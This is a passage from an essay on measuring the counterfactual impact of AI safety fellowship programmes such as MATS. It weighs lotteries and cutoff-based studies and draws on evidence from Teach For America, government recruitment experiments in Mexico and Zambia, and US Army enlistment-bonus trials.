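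Kidd also argued that more evaluation takes place than the public record shows. Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them, and he expects that it has done the same for other large grantees. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned a public assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. ML4Good's experience is consistent with this, since it wrote its assessment for a funder and published it only when someone asked why such assessments were missing.

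Private evaluations may well be better than the published ones, but outsiders can't check whether they account for what participants would otherwise have done. One critic noted that a grantmaker's job is to choose the best available grants, which doesn't require a careful estimate of any one programme's effect. Funders do sometimes examine a programme's figures closely. Cotra, for example, halved 80,000 Hours's estimate for its top-rated career changes. Outsiders know about that because 80,000 Hours published it, and a funder could have made a similar discount to MATS's or BlueDot's figures without other donors knowing.

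Kidd would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, and would fund an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell if that weren't a conflict of interest. He doubts that a general evaluator could do the work, because researchers disagree about whether even some of the field's best-known methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, have made AI safer. Counting jobs and papers can't resolve these disagreements.

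Judging the value of alumni's work requires a view on which research is promising, but checking whether someone works at a safety organisation 18 months after applying does not. That information is often on LinkedIn. Programmes already have the names of everyone they turned down, so they could compare accepted and rejected applicants to help estimate whether alumni would have entered the field anyway.

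## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

None of the programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison between the people it trained and people it didn't. The closest attempts come from related fields. An animal advocacy charity offered career advice to people chosen at random, the organisers of an effective altruism conference surveyed people who had not attended, and two programmes for young people followed up applicants they had rejected.

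### Two trials of career advice

Animal Advocacy Careers ran randomised trials of two services with people who applied in the second half of 2020. One was an advising call of about an hour, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers. The other was a nine-week online course on effective animal advocacy that ended with help making a career plan. For each service, the charity invited a random half of the applicants and emailed the rest to say it couldn't help them. It had publicly registered both trials beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

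| | Advising calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course, 42 finished it |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both groups. It scored their attitudes, career plans, career-related behaviour such as applying for jobs, and how much they thought their expected impact had changed. It compared everyone it had invited, including people who never started the course, with everyone it had not invited. Leaving out those who never started would have brought back the selection effect that the lottery had removed.

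People invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on the charity's behaviour scale. The share who had found a role they thought could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher, and the share who had changed which non-profits they supported was about 20 percentage points higher. People invited to the course scored 0.67 points higher on career plans, roughly equivalent to a further 10% of them substantially changing their long-term plans. Neither the call nor the course appeared to change attitudes.

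Animal Advocacy Careers called this tentative evidence that both services worked, but said it had predicted larger effects. Few of the differences on individual questions were statistically significant. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them significant. With 134 people, the trial of calls could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more in a yes-or-no outcome, so it was too small to confirm a 10-point increase in the share of people who found a new role.

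Dropout was a more serious problem. Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of them were in the control group, who had less reason to help a charity that had turned them down. David Reinstein, who gave feedback on the trials, pointed out that the respondents in the two groups also differed in traits that the services could not have affected. The groups were no longer as similar as the lottery had made them. Researchers can calculate the largest and smallest effects that the missing answers would allow, but Reinstein warned that this range is usually very wide when many people drop out.

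The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids missing replies and doesn't depend on people's wish to please the charity. It found these results promising too, but it had judged the jobs subjectively, and most people had probably not had time to carry out a new plan. Reinstein urged the charity to check again later, using raters who didn't know who had been invited.

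Animal Advocacy Careers used the course trial only for rough estimates of its placements in 2021. From 2022 it relied on interviews instead.

### Conference attendees and people who stayed away

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who helped to organise a 2023 effective altruism conference in Melbourne, surveyed attendees beforehand and again about six months later. They had no lottery to provide a comparison group, so they gave the same surveys to non-attendees from the movement's Australian mailing list and its Facebook groups. They then compared how much each group had changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start out different but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

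The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months and had 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 3.1 events and 4.9 friends for the others. Attendees had given less to its causes, A$839 compared with A$2,430. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspected that many attendees were students and many of the others were professionals, but they had not asked anyone's age.

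Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed differently in the two groups. Attendees' donations hardly changed, while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't think the conference had caused this. Some Australians give once a year, just before the tax year ends in June, and the first survey's six-month window included June while the second's did not.

The organisers published the null result in 2024, although it was unflattering to their own conference. About 42% of the people who took the first survey did not take the second, which left 78 people in total. In the comments, a researcher calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. This is the shift that would result if a fifth of attendees moved up one step, for example from reading about the movement monthly to reading about it weekly.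 The study would have needed about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A member of the team that oversees these conferences added that most of the conferences' value probably comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. If one attendee in ten does, the study would have included about four such people. The survey also measured engagement with the movement, which can stay the same while a career changes. One commenter was already donating half his income and running a local group when he moved into biosecurity, which he believed had greatly increased his impact.

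### Following up applicants who were turned down

Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than people on a mailing list, because they wanted to take part. Two programmes have tried this.

Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes a free six-month programme in 2022–23 for students and people early in their careers, mostly newcomers to effective altruism. About 400 people applied, and 21 finished. The organisers sent a survey to the 30 best applicants they had rejected, leaving out those already heavily involved in the movement, and offered a $20 gift card.

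Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their careers in ways that would make them more impactful, as did 71% of rejected applicants. The programme cost about $11,000 per fellow. Counting only the 21-point difference, that is roughly $52,000 for each additional person who reported such a change.

Even this gap is very uncertain, because only 14 of the 30 rejected applicants replied. Depending on what the other 16 did, the share among all 30 could be anywhere from 33% to 87%. Impact Academy had also chosen the fellows because they seemed more promising, and it did not survey the rejected applicants when the programme began. For its main measure, it instead used fellows' answers and its own judgement to estimate how much of each change it had caused.

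Leaf, which runs programmes for talented British teenagers, made a similar comparison after a 2023 residential programme that drew 755 applicants. According to Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, it worked with the researcher Michael Noetel to compare accepted and narrowly rejected applicants three months later, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost, and it stopped prioritising residential programmes. It moved to online courses, partly because they cost much less and their participants reported changing their plans about as often. But Leaf had no rejected applicants to compare these participants with, so it has not tested the courses in the same way.

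Trials with larger samples can measure where people actually go. Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) gave randomly chosen high-achieving African graduates mentoring and money to apply to graduate school. Their rate of enrolment in Europe or North America was nearly double the control group's 16%. That is evidence that advice and modest funding can redirect able people who face practical barriers. AI safety fellows may face lower barriers, and the trial doesn't show who would otherwise have had the university places.

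### A study that programmes could run on past applicants

Thomas-Walters proposed that AI safety programmes run a regression discontinuity study using applicants they have already turned down. Researchers have applied this method to science grants and a start-up accelerator.

1. Programmes agree on a definition of success before anyone looks at the data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
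2. Each programme retrieves its old application scores and its cutoff. It must either ask past applicants for consent or document a legal justification, since they gave their details for another purpose.
3. Researchers put the scores on one scale, for example by subtracting each round's cutoff and dividing by the spread of its scores. Zero then means "just admitted" in every round.
4. Someone who doesn't know who was admitted looks up what people on both sides of zero are doing now, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings.
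5. The researchers estimate how far the share working in AI safety jumps at zero.

Researchers could look people up instead of relying on alumni surveys, which MATS (2026), in an analysis of its own selection process, describes as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Recording when each person got their first safety job would help to separate people who entered the field sooner from people who would not otherwise have entered, since the gap at 18 months includes both. Researchers would also have to count publications after the same length of time for everyone. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, 62% of one cohort had published something after about two years, compared with 14% of another cohort about six months after it finished.

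Publicly agreeing on the definition and analysis would also guard against selective reporting. One commenter pointed out that a programme could run the study privately and release the results only if favourable.

### How many people the study would need

If two groups of n people each have shares near one half, the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about:

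2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

A reasonable guess is that roughly half of participants, and roughly half of narrowly rejected applicants, would go on to work full-time on AI safety. MATS reported that 61% of the 36 scholars in one extension programme were doing so within five months, and the share would presumably be somewhat lower among the rejected applicants.

The formula applies to a simple comparison of two averages. A discontinuity study needs more people to detect the same gap. Applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway, so researchers fit a line through the results on each side of the cutoff and compare the heights of the two lines at the cutoff. If applicants' scores are spread evenly, each line's height there is twice as uncertain as the average of the same people, so the smallest detectable gap doubles.

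| People on each side of the cutoff | Simple comparison | Discontinuity study |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (about one LASR Labs cohort) | 51 points | None |
| 60 | 26 points | 51 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 13 points |

If BlueDot's 2022 course brought in all 20 of the new entrants it claims out of 342 students, it raised entry into the field by about 6 percentage points. A selective fellowship might have a larger effect on its fellows, especially if helping people enter sooner counts, but a study of a single cohort could detect only a very large effect.

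Thomas-Walters accepts this and wants programmes to pool their data. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If a quarter of them were just above a cutoff and there were as many near-misses just below it, each side would have roughly 550 people, enough for a discontinuity study to detect a gap of about 17 points. Pooling would hide differences between programmes, and a weak bootcamp could make an excellent fellowship look less effective. If the data are too thin, Thomas-Walters suggests comparing those just admitted with those just rejected. That needs a quarter as many people, but it counts any remaining difference in ability as an effect of the programme.

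A small study that finds no effect would not prove that fellowships don't work. To conclude that, researchers would have to rule out any effect large enough to matter. One commenter worried that funders would ignore this difference.

### Finding a usable cutoff

Thomas-Walters assumes that applicants a few points apart are nearly interchangeable. She cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating barely moved, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

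MATS similarly found that, in three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A timed programming test predicted who got in, but not how well they did. The performance results cover only people who were admitted, so the scores may still separate strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool.

Noisy scores make it fairer to compare applicants just above and below a cutoff, since luck decides which side a borderline applicant lands on. But competitive fellowships may not have a single cutoff. For summer 2026, MATS used language models to score about 2,200 applicants, and the top 600 or so went on to the last stage, where mentors or small teams of mentors ranked the people who had applied to them. About 120 people got offers.

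The line at 600 is almost useless for this purpose. Mentors hardly ever ranked applicants just above it, so crossing it barely raised their chance of a place. If crossing it raised that chance by 2 percentage points, and a place raised the chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, the share in safety careers would jump by only 0.6 percentage points at the line. MATS also made exceptions to its score cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked about 11% of one group let through on a model's recommendation, and about 19% of those who advanced in the usual way.

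The useful comparison is between the last person each mentor accepted and the first one they passed over. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list that summer, so one round would provide at most about 60 such pairs. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, many mentors have room for only one or two people, so the last person accepted may also be the mentor's first choice, and the runner-up may be clearly weaker.

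Other programmes admit everyone who reaches a fixed standard. An ML4Good assessor described rounds in which 15 of 100 applicants passed, although there was room for 25. A fixed standard suits a discontinuity study if the scores are consistent. Another commenter, who had managed technical hiring, recalled a round that failed because the interviewers had different ideas of what a strong candidate was, a difference that was not visible in the final scores. Programmes could test for this by comparing two assessors' scores for the same application.

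### What the margin misses

A discontinuity study measures the effect only near the cutoff, so Thomas-Walters says it would help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily whether the fellowship should exist. If one fellow in 60 does half the good, the study would probably miss the fellowship's effect on that person.

How much this matters depends on how well programmes can spot the applicants who will go on to do best. If these people often look average when they apply, as the ratings of the 60 researchers suggest, some of them will be near the cutoff and so in the study. The ML4Good assessor, however, could not remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be among the best. Programmes could settle this with little effort by comparing their old scores with what alumni have done since.

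A programme may also give people knowledge that doesn't show on LinkedIn. A bootcamp graduate who returns to a software company and later argues for safer products there would count as a failure.

### Rejected applicants who get in elsewhere

Near-miss applicants who want to work on AI safety will often try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-timers, so nearly half of the people mentors ranked had applied before. MATS had presumably turned most of them down. MATS is now moving to three fellowships a year, which gives someone rejected today about four more chances within the study's 18 months.

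Some rejected applicants join a different programme. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow admitted for autumn 2026 reports earlier rejections from the Astra Fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship. Of the 14 rejected applicants who answered Impact Academy's survey, four had done something similar instead. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends that organisations send rejected people who need more training to less advanced fellowships. That is probably good for the field, but it makes the programmes harder to evaluate.

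Suppose that doing any fellowship raises a person's chance of being in the field at 18 months from 30% to 60%, and that half of the applicants who were narrowly rejected find another fellowship. Then 45% of the rejected group will be in the field, and comparing them with participants will give an estimated effect of 15 percentage points instead of 30. Detecting the smaller effect takes about four times as many people.

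The figure of 15 points is correct for a funder asking what would happen if one fellowship closed and the others had room for its applicants. It is far too low for a funder who supports most of the fellowships and wants to know what they achieve together. Researchers can calculate the larger figure by dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in participation. Here all the admitted applicants and half of the near-misses did a fellowship, so the calculation is 15 / (1 − 0.5) = 30 points. This works only if the other fellowships are about as good, and if rejection affects people's careers only by keeping them out of a fellowship.

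A commenter on Fodor and Tidmarsh's study noted that people rejected from a conference can feel unimportant and drift away, which would not happen if there had been no conference. Comparing participants with these people would make a programme look better than it is.

### The dispute over a lottery

A commenter accustomed to global health research replied to Thomas-Walters's audit in 2026, suggesting that MATS randomly select one round's fellows from among its best applicants and follow both the fellows and the applicants not selected, perhaps for three to five years. The commenter thought this could measure the overall effect and also show whether fellows get more jobs but not better ones, or whether more of them go into safety instead of making AI more powerful.

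Kidd doubted that a lottery would be worthwhile. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts, and that giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm by wasting the mentors' time. He considers strong mentors much scarcer than strong fellows. MATS also can't impose a lottery on its mentors, since they are volunteers and the best ones want to work only with the strongest applicants. The most valuable outcomes, such as new organisations and leading research roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. Kidd also asked what MATS would do differently once it had the results.

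The disagreement about lotteries is mainly over how useful mentors' rankings are. The commenter in favour replied that a lottery among applicants who are all good enough sacrifices little if they barely differ. Another thought that the order of the best 2n applicants for n places is mostly noise. Many people in effective altruism believe that the gap between the first and second tier is huge, in which case a lottery would sacrifice a lot. The low predictive power of MATS's application data supports the view that rankings matter little, but mentors also judge things that those data don't include.

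Commenters also disagreed about whether random selection is fair. One called it a bit savage to reject a programme's best applicant by chance at a critical point in their career. Others replied that applicants could agree to the rules beforehand, and that those who lost the draw could get a certificate saying they had qualified. A milder option would randomly assign people to one of two programmes, so that everyone gets a place, but this would show only which programme works better.

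Thomas-Walters replied that Kidd's urgency supports her own proposal, because a study of past applicants would not change any cohort or ask mentors to take people they had not chosen. It would also avoid the 18-month wait, since that time has already passed for people who applied in 2023 and 2024. Kidd suggested a database of how everyone in AI safety entered the field, and Kairos is building one for programme participants and job applicants who consent. Such a database would need to include people who applied but never entered the field, or it would repeat the main fault of Coefficient Giving's surveys.

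A smaller lottery might also satisfy the mentors. A fellowship could let each mentor who is torn between two people for a last place toss a coin, so no mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't want. If 50 MATS mentors did this in each of three rounds, there would be 150 winners and 150 losers after a year, enough to detect a gap of about 16 percentage points between the two groups. Fodor and Tidmarsh's proposal to admit 30 of about 60 borderline conference applicants by chance could detect only a gap of 36 points or more.

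## Teach For America and other public-service recruitment

Researchers have already run the kind of cutoff study that Thomas-Walters proposed, using applicants to Teach For America (TFA). TFA is an American non-profit that recruits high-achieving graduates, trains them over a summer and places them for two years in schools that mostly serve poor children. School districts pay them the same as other new teachers. Since it began in 1990, TFA has received more than 680,000 applications and trained 68,000 teachers, according to Education Next (2022).

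TFA wants its teachers to help their pupils during their two years in the classroom and to become lifelong advocates for better education in poor areas, whether or not they go on teaching. The second aim resembles that of an AI safety fellowship, which hopes to change what people do after it ends. Critics object that many TFA teachers leave by the end of their two years. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, asked instead whether they stay in education longer than they would have without TFA.

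### One extra line in an offer letter

In 2010, more than 46,000 people applied to Teach For America for just over 4,000 places. Yet roughly a fifth of the people it admits turn it down. In *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep*, Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017) tested a way to persuade them to join. They randomly assigned 3,337 admitted applicants to get the usual offer letter and 3,348 to get the same letter with an added line saying that over 84% of the people admitted the year before had joined.

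| Stage | Usual letter | Increase with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 77.3% | 1.7 points |
| Attended summer training | 69.4% | 1.5 points |
| Started teaching | 68.1% | 1.7 points |
| Still teaching in the second semester | 64.3% | 1.5 points |
| Returned for a second year | 58.0% | 2.9 points |

Only the last increase is statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers adjusted for applicants' backgrounds, the increases grew slightly, and the one for accepting the offer became significant too. The line led about 57 more applicants to accept, and about 97 more were teaching at the start of the second year. The second figure is probably too high, unless the line also made people who would have joined anyway less likely to quit.

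The line mainly affected people who were undecided. Of those who later said they had been certain they would join, 95% accepted with the usual letter, and the line made no measurable difference. Among the rest, it raised acceptance from 75% to about 78%. The increase was larger, about 4 points, among people whom TFA's interviewers had rated below the median for agreement with its aims. By the second year, the gap in this group had grown to about 5 points, so the people the line brought in seem to have been no more likely to quit. Coffman and colleagues did not report how well these recruits taught.

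The experiment also doesn't show that the line gave schools more teachers in the long run. According to Dobbie and Fryer, TFA works down its list of applicants until it has filled a set number of places. TFA now puts a similar line in all its offer letters. If more people accept, it can fill the same places with fewer offers, and applicants slightly further down the list miss out. TFA may then get somewhat better teachers, but not more of them.

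Such a line would probably add few people to a small fellowship. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, so a 1.7-point rise in its acceptance rate would add about two fellows.

Money can also change a decision, but mostly for people who are short of it. *Liquidity Affects Job Choice* (Coffman, Conlon and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-year experiment that randomly increased the grants and loans TFA offered to nearly 7,300 prospective teachers who had asked for help with the move into teaching. In the first two years, an extra $600 made no difference to most of them, but those in the worst financial position were more likely to join. A follow-up, *Liquidity for Teachers* (Coffman, Conlon and colleagues, 2023), tracked people for several years using TFA's records, surveys and LinkedIn profiles. The 2019 result is a reason for caution about MATS's finding that 30% of responding alumni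 would have come without a stipend, because a stipend could matter greatly to a few applicants with no savings even if most fellows would manage without it.

### Applicants just above and below the cutoff

Until 2006, TFA admitted people who had certain combinations of interview scores. In 2007 it began to combine the scores into a single prediction of how well each applicant would teach. Interviewers didn't know the cutoff, and they scored applicants months before TFA knew how many places it would have, so they could hardly have raised a favourite's scores just enough to get them admitted.

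TFA had no official cutoff either. Dobbie and Fryer tried every possible cutoff and kept the one that best predicted whom TFA had admitted. Scoring above it raised an applicant's chance of an offer by 42 percentage points and the chance of completing two years' service by about 36. The increases were well below 100 points because TFA reviewed borderline applicants a second time and some people declined their offers. This approach could help AI safety programmes that keep scores but have no fixed pass mark, but would help little where each mentor ranks applicants separately, as at MATS.

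Dobbie and Fryer then surveyed 2007 applicants who had reached the final interview, one to two years after those admitted would have finished teaching. About 2,300 answered. To estimate the effect of serving, they divided the jump in an outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share of applicants who served. The same calculation can correct for rejected fellows who join another fellowship.

| Outcome | TFA alumni | Other applicants | Simple gap | Jump at cutoff | Estimated effect of serving |
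|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a school | 52% | 19% | 32 points | 13 points | 37 points |
| Works anywhere in education | 62% | 24% | 38 points | 15 points | 43 points |

The estimated effect of serving in Teach For America (TFA) is slightly larger than the simple gap between alumni and other applicants. It would be much smaller if selection explained most of that gap. This is the best evidence in any of these fields that a selective programme can move people into a line of work that most of them would not otherwise have entered. Dobbie and Fryer believe that the vast majority of applicants would not have gone into teaching without TFA.

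However, the estimate is very uncertain. The data are consistent with an effect on working in education of about 17 to 69 points. At the bottom of that range, selection would explain more than half of the simple gap. Only 31% of the people contacted responded, although the response rate did not change at the cutoff. People just above the cutoff also had slightly lower college grades than people just below it.

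Half of the applicants who didn't serve still said they were interested in working in education, but only a quarter worked in it. TFA had no statistically significant effect on this interest, but it clearly affected the jobs people took. Perhaps the rejected applicants mainly lacked an easy way into the field, which TFA's alumni already had.

Some alumni might still be at their first school one or two years after the programme, so Dobbie and Fryer also looked at people who applied between 2003 and 2006. They found that this group too was more likely to work in education, up to about five years after finishing. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to be only a speed-up. But this evidence is weaker, because it relies on the older admission rules, and people who met those rules were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer the survey.

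Serving also changed people's beliefs. It made them an estimated 36 percentage points more likely to think that the achievement gap between groups of pupils could be closed, and 38 points more likely to name teachers as the most important influence on pupils' achievement. Some of the estimated effects on beliefs are too large to take literally. Among respondents below the cutoff, 53% strongly disagreed that teachers can do little to ensure that most pupils achieve at a high level. The estimated effect of serving was to raise this share by 65 points, which would bring it to 118%. Either the estimate is too high, or people near the cutoff started well below 53%. Alumni may also have felt they should give answers that reflected well on TFA, whereas they had less reason to misreport where they worked.

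The study had 2,300 respondents, about as many people as are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The smallest jump at the cutoff that it could reliably detect was about 13 points. If a programme applied its cutoff as loosely as TFA did, it would have to raise its participants' chance of working in the field by about 37 points to produce that jump. A pooled study of fellowships could therefore miss an effect of 20 or 30 points, even though an effect that large would be very valuable.

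### When attitudes change but behaviour may not

Mo and Conn (2018) used the admission cutoff to study attitudes in a survey of over 32,000 TFA applicants, published as *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others*. According to Vanderbilt University (2017), serving in TFA brought participants' views on the fairness of American society closer to those of disadvantaged people, and Mo stressed that the change was not just a result of whom TFA selects.

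Such a change affects careers only if people act on it. McAdam and Brandt, in *Assessing the Effects of Voluntary Youth Service*, surveyed people whom TFA had accepted between 1993 and 1998. Those who completed the programme expressed more civic commitment than those who had dropped out or never joined, but they were less active in civic life, gave less to charity and voted less, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon.

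Dobbie and Fryer don't accept such comparisons as evidence of TFA's effect, because the people in them chose whether to serve. Someone who turns down TFA to work for a political campaign, for example, would probably vote and volunteer more than the average teacher. A course that leaves its students more worried about AI has not necessarily changed anyone's career. Conversely, the advising calls in Animal Advocacy Careers' trials seemed to change what people did without changing their attitudes.

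### Higher pay in Mexico

Recruiters for any cause may worry that good pay will attract people who care less about the work. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this when the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. The government advertised a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41, according to J-PAL. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last job.

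The higher salary attracted applicants who scored higher on intelligence and personality tests and were no less inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept a job and helped to fill posts in less attractive municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of labour supply of about 2.

Because 2,254 people applied for 350 posts, better pay could do more to change who got the jobs than how many were filled. The experiment measured applicants' test scores and whether they took the job, so it can't show whether the better-paid recruits did more good for the places where they worked. Higher pay may also sometimes do harm. Ashraf and co-authors, who ran the Zambian experiment, cite Deserranno, who found that expecting higher earnings discouraged people strongly motivated to help others from applying for a charity job that combined health promotion with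 sales.

### Career prospects in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tracked recruits after they started work. In 2010, Zambia's government wanted to hire two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. In half of the 48 districts, chosen at random, posters described the job as a way to "boost your career" and listed more senior medical posts it could lead to. In the other half, posters invited people to serve their community. There were 1,585 applicants, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary by IPA, the non-profit that carried out the research.

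Differences in performance could have come from what recruits expected to gain from the job, as well as from who had applied. To rule out the first explanation, the researchers told all recruits about the same career opportunities and trained them together for a year. They also asked recruits to divide 50 beans among cards that described benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career-poster districts put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others did. After the training, the difference had disappeared.

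The average applicant in the career-poster districts was more able but cared less about helping others. Among the most able applicants, though, those from both groups of districts cared equally. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that someone with good prospects elsewhere would apply for a modestly paid rural health job only if they cared a lot about it. Selection panels mostly hired the most able, so the recruits from the career-poster districts were more able than the others and just as committed.

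They also made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower. The number of posts was the same in both groups of districts, so counting placements would have shown almost no benefit from the better poster.

The promised careers developed slowly. By 2019, only 5 of the first 307 recruits had applied for the training needed for a higher medical post. An AI safety programme that advertises a career path could recruit well for a few years, then lose people's trust if there were too few senior jobs.

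### What applies to AI safety

The Zambian result depends on two conditions that may not hold in AI safety. First, the best applicants must give something up to take the job. An able engineer who joins a small safety non-profit may turn down a much larger salary, which suggests commitment. If a safety team at an AI company pays as well as any other team there, joining it is much weaker evidence of commitment. Second, employers must be able to recognise ability. If they chose at random from a pool that a career-focused message had attracted, they would hire people who cared less on average. MATS's application data only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings, which suggests that its selection is better than random but far from exact.

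Low commitment could also do more damage in AI safety than in public service. A Zambian health worker who cares mainly about promotion may still visit families and weigh their children, but an AI safety fellow who cares mainly about a career in AI may use the training to get a job making AI more powerful.

Dobbie and Fryer's estimate is harder to apply to AI safety because TFA places people in a teaching job for two years, and many could stay in it afterwards. Alumni of a short AI safety fellowship are usually still looking for a job. A closer comparison would be an organisation that gave two-year jobs to people with no previous experience in the field.

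The job markets for teaching and AI safety research also differ. American schools are short of teachers, so a TFA alumnus who stays in teaching may take a job that would otherwise have been hard to fill. Dobbie and Fryer did not measure who would otherwise have held the alumni's jobs. Where many qualified people compete for each junior research post, an equally large effect on participants would add fewer people to the field.

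None of these studies measured the effect of hearing about a field for the first time. The TFA studies began with people who had already applied and so already knew about teaching. In Mexico and Zambia, researchers varied what people learned before they applied, but every site or district advertised the job, so the studies measured the effect of one message relative to another, not relative to none. To measure the effect of telling someone like Max Nadeau that the field exists, researchers would have to compare places that recruiters reach with places that they don't.

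## Military recruiting experiments

Since the late 1970s, the American armed forces have compared places that get more recruiting with places that get less. The government ended the draft in 1972, so the services have to persuade people to join, mainly with recruiters, advertising and cash bonuses. Some of the people who respond would have joined anyway, and Congress wants to know how many extra recruits its money buys.

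Morey and McCann's *Evaluating and Improving Resource Allocation for Navy Recruiting* put the cost of recruiting in the early volunteer years at about $620 million a year, and reported that Congress and its auditors at GAO were worried about how little justification there was for the spending. By 2003, according to GAO's *Military Recruiting*, the services needed more than 200,000 recruits a year and had a budget of nearly $4 billion. Spending on enlistment bonuses rose from $266 million in 2000 to $625 million in 2008, and Congress ordered the Department of Defense to report how well the bonuses worked, according to *Do Bonuses Affect Enlistment and Reenlistment?* by RAND, a non-profit research institute that has done much of the analysis.

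Economists have mostly estimated these effects from natural differences between places and years, as the National Academies explain. The services have also run experiments, some badly. Haggstrom (1975), in *The Pitfalls of Manpower Experimentation*, called an Army test of shorter terms in the reserves "a particularly good example of how not to conduct a field study".

### A larger bonus in some areas

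In 1980 only 22% of the Army's new male recruits were "high-quality", the Army's term for those who had finished high school and scored in the upper half on an aptitude test. The Department of Defense asked Congress for larger enlistment bonuses. The House and Senate disagreed, and compromised by ordering a test. *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* (Polich, Dertouzos and Press, 1986) describes how RAND designed the test and what happened.

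From July 1982 to June 1984, the Army varied the bonus it paid to high-quality recruits who signed up for certain hard-to-fill jobs, mostly in the infantry, armour and artillery. In areas with 70% of the country's young people, it kept the existing bonus of $5,000 for four years' service. In areas with another 15%, it raised the bonus to $8,000. In the rest, it offered $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three.

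RAND divided the country into 66 areas and randomly assigned them to groups. It rejected any assignment that left the groups too different in past enlistment, unemployment and other characteristics. The Army refused to cut bonuses anywhere, so the experiment compares larger bonuses with smaller ones and can't show what would happen with none.

The comparison areas mattered because the country was in a recession. The Army signed up about 54,000 high-quality men in the 1982 fiscal year and 67,000 in 1983, and comparing only those totals would have made the bonus appear responsible for much of the rise. Polich and colleagues instead measured how much faster enlistment grew where the bonus was larger. They also estimated that when the unemployment rate rose by a tenth, for example from 8.5% to about 9.4%, high-quality enlistment rose by about 9%, roughly twice the effect of the larger bonuses.

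### New recruits, different jobs and longer terms

A larger bonus can bring in new people, draw recruits from one job to another, or persuade them to serve longer. Before the test, members of Congress presumed a larger bonus would bring in new people, while Army managers expected it mainly to change which jobs recruits chose.

Polich and colleagues estimated that the $8,000 bonus could raise the number of high-quality recruits by 4.1%, and the combined offer by 5.0%. The estimate for the $8,000 bonus is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 9%. They then projected a year's recruiting if the whole country had switched:

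| High-quality recruits | $5,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that qualified for the bonus | 13,800 | 18,900 | 20,500 |
| Other Army jobs | 42,400 | 39,600 | 38,600 |
| All jobs | 56,200 | 58,600 | 59,100 |
| Years of service promised | 185,600 | 197,000 | 201,100 |

The $8,000 bonus would add about 5,100 recruits to the qualifying jobs, but other jobs would lose about 2,800, so the Army as a whole would gain only about 2,300.

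Years of service rose by 6.1% with the $8,000 bonus and 8.4% with the combined offer. These increases were larger than those in the number of recruits because some people who would have joined anyway signed longer contracts. The $4,000 offer nearly doubled the share of recruits in qualifying jobs who signed for three years, mostly by moving people up from two-year contracts. The number of four-year contracts did not fall much, although some officials had feared that the offer would draw people away from them.

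AI safety funders could make the same mistake as the officer. If a funder offered generous stipends for research on one kind of safety problem, more people would probably work on it, but many might come from other safety research. The funder may be happy with that, as the Army was happy to fill its infantry, but it would be wrong to count all of them as additions to the field.

### The cost of one more recruit

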